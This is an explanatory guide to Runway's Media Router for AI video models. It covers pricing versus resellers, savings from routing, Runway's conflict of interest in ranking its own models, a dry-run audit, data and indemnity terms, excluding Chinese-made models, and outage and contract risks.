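Runway checks both the prompt and any images, and it suspends accounts with too many blocked requests. It therefore advises customers who need their own check to run it before sending requests to Runway. An extra check is most useful for products whose users write their own prompts. A shop that animates its own product photos will probably have few requests blocked.

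### Prices elsewhere

Like Cloudflare, the API seller Runware sells Gen-4.5 at Runway's price. In August 2026, Runware's *Runway* also listed Gen-4 Turbo at $0.05 a second and Aleph 2.0 at $0.28 a second, the same as Runway's rates in November. Customers therefore pay the same for these models whether they buy from Runware or directly from Runway.

Even if prices for Runway's own models match, its rates for other companies' models may not be competitive. A customer who mostly gets one outside model from the router should compare Runway's rate with the maker's. A difference of one cent per second comes to $500 over 10,000 five-second clips.

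Temporary offers can matter more than normal rates. In August, Runware advertised 70% off Alibaba's WAN 3.0. If its full price matched Runway's 10 credits a second at 720p, a five-second clip would have cost 15 cents, a cent less than the cheapest option on Runway's list in November. Media Router could not have used that offer because it chooses only among models in Runway's catalogue, at Runway's prices.

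Large customers may pay less than list prices. In autumn 2026, Runway offered enterprises two free months of usage if they signed by 31 October. On a one-year contract with steady use, that would be worth about a sixth of the bill, though the terms may limit the offer.

### When routing saves money

If the shop switches from Gen-4.5 to a router set to prioritize cost, its bill for 10,000 five-second clips falls from $6,000 to $1,600. It would save the same $4,400 by naming Grok Imagine Lite in its code, so the saving comes from accepting a cheaper model rather than from routing. A fixed cheap model saves just as much as long as prices don't change and every request has the same length, resolution and other settings.

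Routing has more to offer when the requests vary. Here is a mixed order of 10,000 clips, each made from one start image:

| Clips | Request | Cheapest model | Credits per clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 5 seconds, 720p | Grok Imagine Lite | 16 | $1,120 |
| 2,000 | 5 seconds, 1080p | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 51 | $1,020 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds, 720p | Kling 4.0 Flash | 188 | $1,880 |

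The whole order costs $4,020. None of these three models could handle all of it, since Grok Imagine Lite and Gemini are limited to 15 seconds and Kling 4.0 Flash makes only 720p video. WAN 3.0 is the cheapest single model that could, and it would cost $7,500. Using the cheapest model for each kind of request therefore saves 46%.

A developer could get the same saving with a few lines of code that choose one of the three models based on length and resolution. The router's advantage over such code is that nobody has to keep it up to date. At November's rates, Gen-4 Turbo would have been the cheapest model for the five-second 720p clip in September, but Grok Imagine Lite undercut it on 1 October. A developer who had hard-coded Gen-4 Turbo in September and not updated the code since would now be paying $900 more than necessary for every 10,000 clips.

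Whether that saving justifies a router depends mostly on volume. At 10,000 clips a month, it would pay for someone to check the price list regularly, and changing the model takes little work. At 100 clips a month, the saving is $9, which is too little to justify paying much attention to either the router or the price list.

A router with an allow list written in September would have cost the shop the same extra $900 until somebody added Grok Imagine Lite to the list.

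## Risks when the seller also chooses the model

A customer who leaves the catalogue open gets a price cut like that one automatically, but lets Runway decide which model replaces which. Runway has a financial interest in that decision because it makes some of the models it ranks and resells others at margins it does not publish.

### Runway's interest in the choice

Runway has a financial interest in choosing the model with the higher margin, which need not be its own. Suppose Gen-4.5 and a rival's model both cost the customer 60 credits a clip. If Runway spends 30 credits on computing for its own clip and pays the rival 50 for the other, it keeps 30 credits on the first and 10 on the second, a difference of $2,000 over 10,000 clips. These margins are invented, and the real ones could favor the rival's model. If Runway kept 20% of a 150-credit clip from Seedance 2.5, it would also earn 30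 credits.

There is no public evidence that Runway acts on this interest. The gen-ai.news summary of the September test does not break down the router's choices by model, though Runway's full article may. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because Runway's Gen-4 Turbo was probably the cheapest model for short 720p clips at the time, so a router set to minimize cost should have picked it often.

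The conflict of interest also affects only some requests. According to the API reseller Apiframe, Runway's two general video models make only silent clips at 720p, so the router can't choose them for requests that need sound or 1080p. When customers prefer low cost, they can check the router's choice against the price list, where Runway's models are now seldom the cheapest. Runway could most easily hide favoritism when a customer asks for quality or speed in silent 720p video or still images.

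Runway answers such worries by saying that customers can see which model they got and exclude any they don't want. It tells buyers on AWS Marketplace that they can read back and audit every routing decision. Customers can confirm that the router stayed within the allow list and the price ceiling. But if a router set to quality picks Gen-4.5, the response includes no score to show why it beat Seedance or Kling. Customers could exclude Gen-4.5, but they still wouldn't know whether it was a good choice.

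### An audit with dry runs

Customers can test the ranking themselves with free dry runs. An audit could work like this:

1. Write 20 requests typical of what the company orders. Include several for silent 720p video, which Runway's own models can win.
2. Save three configurations that differ only in their preference (cost, latency or quality), with no lists or price ceilings and with the capacity fallback off.
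3. Send every request through all three on the same day each week, which takes 60 dry runs.
4. Record the chosen models and estimated costs, and save that day's catalogue and price list.

Each preference needs a different comparison:

| Preference | Compare the choice with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | That day's price list | A cheaper eligible model was available |
| Latency | Waiting times on real orders | Another eligible model is regularly faster |
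| Quality | An independent ranking for the same task | Another eligible model is far ahead |

The cost comparison is the most conclusive. If the router had still picked Gen-4 Turbo for the five-second clip a week after the cheaper Grok Imagine Lite arrived on 1 October, the customer could have asked Runway to explain the choice and cited the extra cost.

Independent quality rankings have margins of error and often disagree, so only large gaps between models should count. A ten-point lead would prove nothing. In the Artificial Analysis ranking from spring 2026, HappyHorse 1.0 led Gen-4.5 by at least 147 points, which means viewers would be expected to prefer HappyHorse in about 70% of comparisons or more. Putting Gen-4.5 first for text-to-video at that time would have required a good explanation.

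Customers can probably recover the whole ranking, too. They would send a request with the preference set to quality, add the chosen model to the deny list, and repeat until no model is left. With 15 eligible models, this takes 16 dry runs, the last of which returns an error. The models would be chosen in order from best to worst in Runway's estimation, provided that removing one doesn't change the order of the others.

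An audit like this can detect broken rules, unexplained price increases, slow updates and a consistent preference for Runway's models, but it can't establish the reason for that preference. Runway may simply have better data on its own models, or it may value smooth motion more than the voters do. Twenty suspicious choices also aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence, because a single ranking could have produced them all. A more informative test would be to compare how Runway ranks new models from itself and its rivals. If its own go straight to the top while rivals' models wait weeks for a ranking, that would be harder to explain innocently.

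Dry runs also can't show whether real requests are routed the same way, so the audit should include the model names from some paid requests. Customers should be careful how they use these records, because Runway (2026) prohibits enterprise customers from using the service to build "similar or competitive products", which might include a router of their own.

### New models and a consistent look

Even a fair router can cause trouble by changing models at the wrong moment. Nine of the 27 video models in Runway's late-October catalogue were added that month, and the router could immediately choose any of them for customers without an allow list.

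Suppose a shop is making a two-clip campaign from one product photograph, with the router's preference set to cost. It orders the first clip on 30 September and the second on 2 October. At November's rates, the router should pick Gen-4 Turbo for the first clip, at 25 credits, and Grok Imagine Lite for the second, at 16. The second clip is nine cents cheaper, but the product's movement or the lighting may not match the first, and viewers will see the clips side by side.

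If the shop remakes the first clip with Grok Imagine Lite so that the two match, it will have paid 57 credits in all, compared with 50 if it had stayed with Gen-4 Turbo.

An allow list containing only Gen-4 Turbo prevents the switch, but it also makes the router useless, since the shop would get neither the lower price nor a better model. For a campaign of 50 clips, the shop would give up $4.50 in savings, which is a small price for a consistent look. For 100,000 unrelated product clips, it would give up $9,000 for a consistency that few viewers would notice.

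A reasonable compromise is to let the router choose a model only at the start of each campaign. The shop would send a dry run, generate a few samples, and lock the chosen model until the last clip is finished. If the capacity fallback is on, the shop should lock the model even for clips ordered on the same afternoon, because a busy account can send neighbouring requests to different models. Locking the model removes one cause of mismatched clips, though a single model can still produce them.

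### Training, data and security terms

When a router can send a photograph to any of a dozen companies, the customer needs to know what each may do with it. Runway's answer depends on how the customer signed up. Runway's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) covers developers who buy API access without an enterprise contract, and its terms are much less protective:

| | Standard terms, 11 May 2026 | Enterprise terms, 1 June 2026 |
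|---|---|---|
| Training by Runway | Allowed on inputs and outputs | Not allowed |
| Intellectual-property claims | Customer protects Runway | Each side protects the other against certain claims |
| Content after the contract ends | Runway may delete it | Customer can request an export for 30 days |

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found no substantive change in Runway's standard terms by 5 September. When it announced Runway Dev, Runway promised not to train on customers' data, but a developer on the standard terms should not rely on that promise without a separate agreement.

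Outside suppliers face stricter rules than Runway does. According to Runway's *Enterprise FAQ* (2026), every outside model provider has agreed by contract not to train on customers' content. If those contracts cover all of Runway's customers, then when a shop on the standard terms sends a photograph to Seedance, Runway is allowed to train on it but the model's supplier is not.

Runway also reviews each supplier's security and certifications, and reassesses critical suppliers at least once a year. Outside auditors check these controls as part of SOC 2 Type II, a common audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Runway negotiates data retention terms for every model and supports zero retention, but its announcement omits the retention periods and whether zero retention is the default. A customer with sensitive material should get these details in writing for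 every model on its allow list.

Foundry, which makes software for visual-effects studios, leaves this review to the customer. According to Foundry's *Supported models*, the studio's own contract with each provider governs the studio's data, and Foundry advises studios to have their lawyers read every provider's terms. This is slower than relying on Runway's review, but the studio can enforce the terms directly against the provider.

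### Who pays for a copyright claim

Runway's enterprise indemnity, its promise to cover certain legal costs, extends to third-party models, according to the company's FAQ. The enterprise terms also count these models as part of Runway's "Services" unless the order provides otherwise. The types of claims the indemnity covers matter more than its inclusion of outside models.

Until June 2026, Runway's indemnity covered only patent claims. Somantix Ledger's *Runway Widens IP Defense Beyond Patents, But Outputs Stay On You* explains that it now covers all intellectual property, including copyright, but still applies only to claims that Runway's service infringes someone's rights. It excludes claims arising from the customer's own inputs, and Runway gives no warranty that the outputs are legal to use.

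If a film studio sues a shop for using a service that includes a model trained on the studio's films, the indemnity appears to cover the claim, because it is about the service. If the studio sues because a cartoon character in the shop's advertisement looks like one of its own, the claim is about the output, and the shop would probably have to defend itself. The shop might also have to defend Runway if the studio sued Runway over the same clip, because the enterprise terms make customers responsible for claims that their content, including outputs, infringes somebody's rights. The terms exclude claims caused by Runway's own negligence, misconduct or breach of contract.

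The contract limits most liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to intellectual-property indemnities. This exception covers both Runway's indemnity to the customer and the customer's indemnity to Runway, though Somantix Ledger counts it in the customer's favor.

All this conflicts with Runway's promise on AWS Marketplace that "Generated output is covered by IP indemnification for commercial use." A customer can't safely rely on that promise, because both sides agree in the enterprise terms that they haven't relied on any statement outside the agreement. An individual order takes precedence over those terms, so a customer who wants cover for outputs should have the promise written into its order.

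Studios have already made infringement claims over models in this catalogue. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025 over its Hailuo video service. In February 2026, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance 2.0, which Runway began selling to developers in May. Neither the lawsuit nor the letter proves infringement, but a customer's lawyers should check where both disputes stand before allowing those models.

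Runway's own models have drawn similar accusations. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a risk profile for buyers, refers to leaked documents from 2024 that allegedly showed Runway training on YouTube videos and films without permission. The profile is a weak source on Runway's contracts, since it reports that Runway offers no intellectual-property indemnity, although Runway does offer it to enterprise customers.

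A cautious customer can limit the router to FIBO 1.5 and FIBO Edit 1.5 for still images. According to Runway's catalogue, Bria trained both only on licensed data. None of the catalogue's 27 video models came with the same assurance.

### Excluding Chinese-made models

The allow and deny lists described in Runway's documentation have no setting for a model maker's country, so the documentation does not support the claim that buyers can exclude Chinese-made models with a geographic filter.

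Customers can get the same result by hand, with some work. In late October, 17 of the 27 video models came from Chinese companies: eight from Kling, four from ByteDance, three from Alibaba and two from MiniMax. An allow list of the other ten, from Google, Runway and xAI, is safer than a deny list, which would not have blocked Kling 4.0 Flash or Seedance 2.5 Flash in November.

Excluding Chinese models does not raise the price of a five-second 720p clip, because xAI makes the cheapest model. Longer clips are harder to make without them, because all four models that the catalogue listed with a 30-second maximum were Chinese.

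Some buyers care more about where their data goes than about who made a model. Runway says its suppliers for Seedance and Kling have confirmed that they will not process customers' data in China. It said this in April, before its developers could use either model family, and did not mention Alibaba or MiniMax. A buyer with a rule about data location should ask about those two companies separately.

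### Outages and the cost of leaving

If a model's supplier has an outage, Media Router may not switch models, since Runway describes no automatic retry with a different one. The customer's software has to detect the failure and resend the request with a second configuration that excludes the failed model. If the supplier's whole service is down, that configuration should exclude all of the supplier's models.

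Runway offers enterprise customers 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers should ask whether this includes outages at outside suppliers. If it doesn't, and a supplier is available 99.5% of the time and fails independently of Runway, both will be working 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995), which leaves more than four hours of downtime a month. A backup model from a second, equally reliable supplier would cut that to about 44 minutes, almost all of it from Runway's own outages, which switching models within Runway can't prevent.

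A customer who needs more protection has to keep an account with another provider. This is practical for many of the models, since Cloudflare sells both Seedance 2.5 and Gen-4.5. But Runway and Cloudflare use different request formats, so the customer has to write and test the second integration before an outage.

WaveSpeedAI advises developers to separate what the user wants from the instructions for any particular model. A shop's software would then store "a five-second product video from this photograph" in its own format and translate it for whichever service it used. Media Router translates requests in a similar way, but only for models that Runway sells.

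A customer that uses only the router can leave Runway fairly easily, though it loses its saved configurations and has to find another way to choose models. Leaving is harder for a company that has built on Runway's Workflows or Recipes, which it would have to rebuild, or on its Characters, which Runway sells only on its own platform. The company would also need to review the contracts and security of its new suppliers, which Runway had done for it.

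The contract can also delay a customer who wants to leave. Unless an order says otherwise, enterprise agreements renew for a year at a time, and customers must give notice at least 60 days before the order expires to prevent renewal. For an order that ends on 31 December, the last day for notice is 1 November. Customers should also negotiate to have any crucial model named in the order. This may offer some protection against losing it, because the enterprise terms bar Runway from removing important features named in an order during its term.

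### Reactions since the launch

Published reactions have been few and mostly brief. AInauten's *Runway launches AI model router as generative media gets crowded* recommended the router to small teams for fast prototyping, but warned that it makes customers dependent on Runway's prices, availability and choice of models. It advised keeping a fallback for critical work, which is good advice because the router has no retry. It also described Runway as becoming a neutral infrastructure layer, which is too generous while Runway ranks its own models by a method it hasn't disclosed.

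Sacra mentions Media Router in its company profile as part of Runway's move towards selling many companies' models, without judging how well it works. gen-ai.news considered the September test more useful to developers than benchmark scores from selected examples, but did not report a test of its own.

Developers' accounts of using the router are harder to find. Runway Dev had no customer reviews on AWS Marketplace in November, four months after the router's launch. Many developers buy directly from Runway, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about how many use the router, but it leaves new buyers with little information besides Runway's own account.

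Comfy, a competitor known for software in which users connect AI models into visual workflows, lists separate prices for a "Comfy Router". It may not choose models automatically, since some companies also call a gateway a "router".
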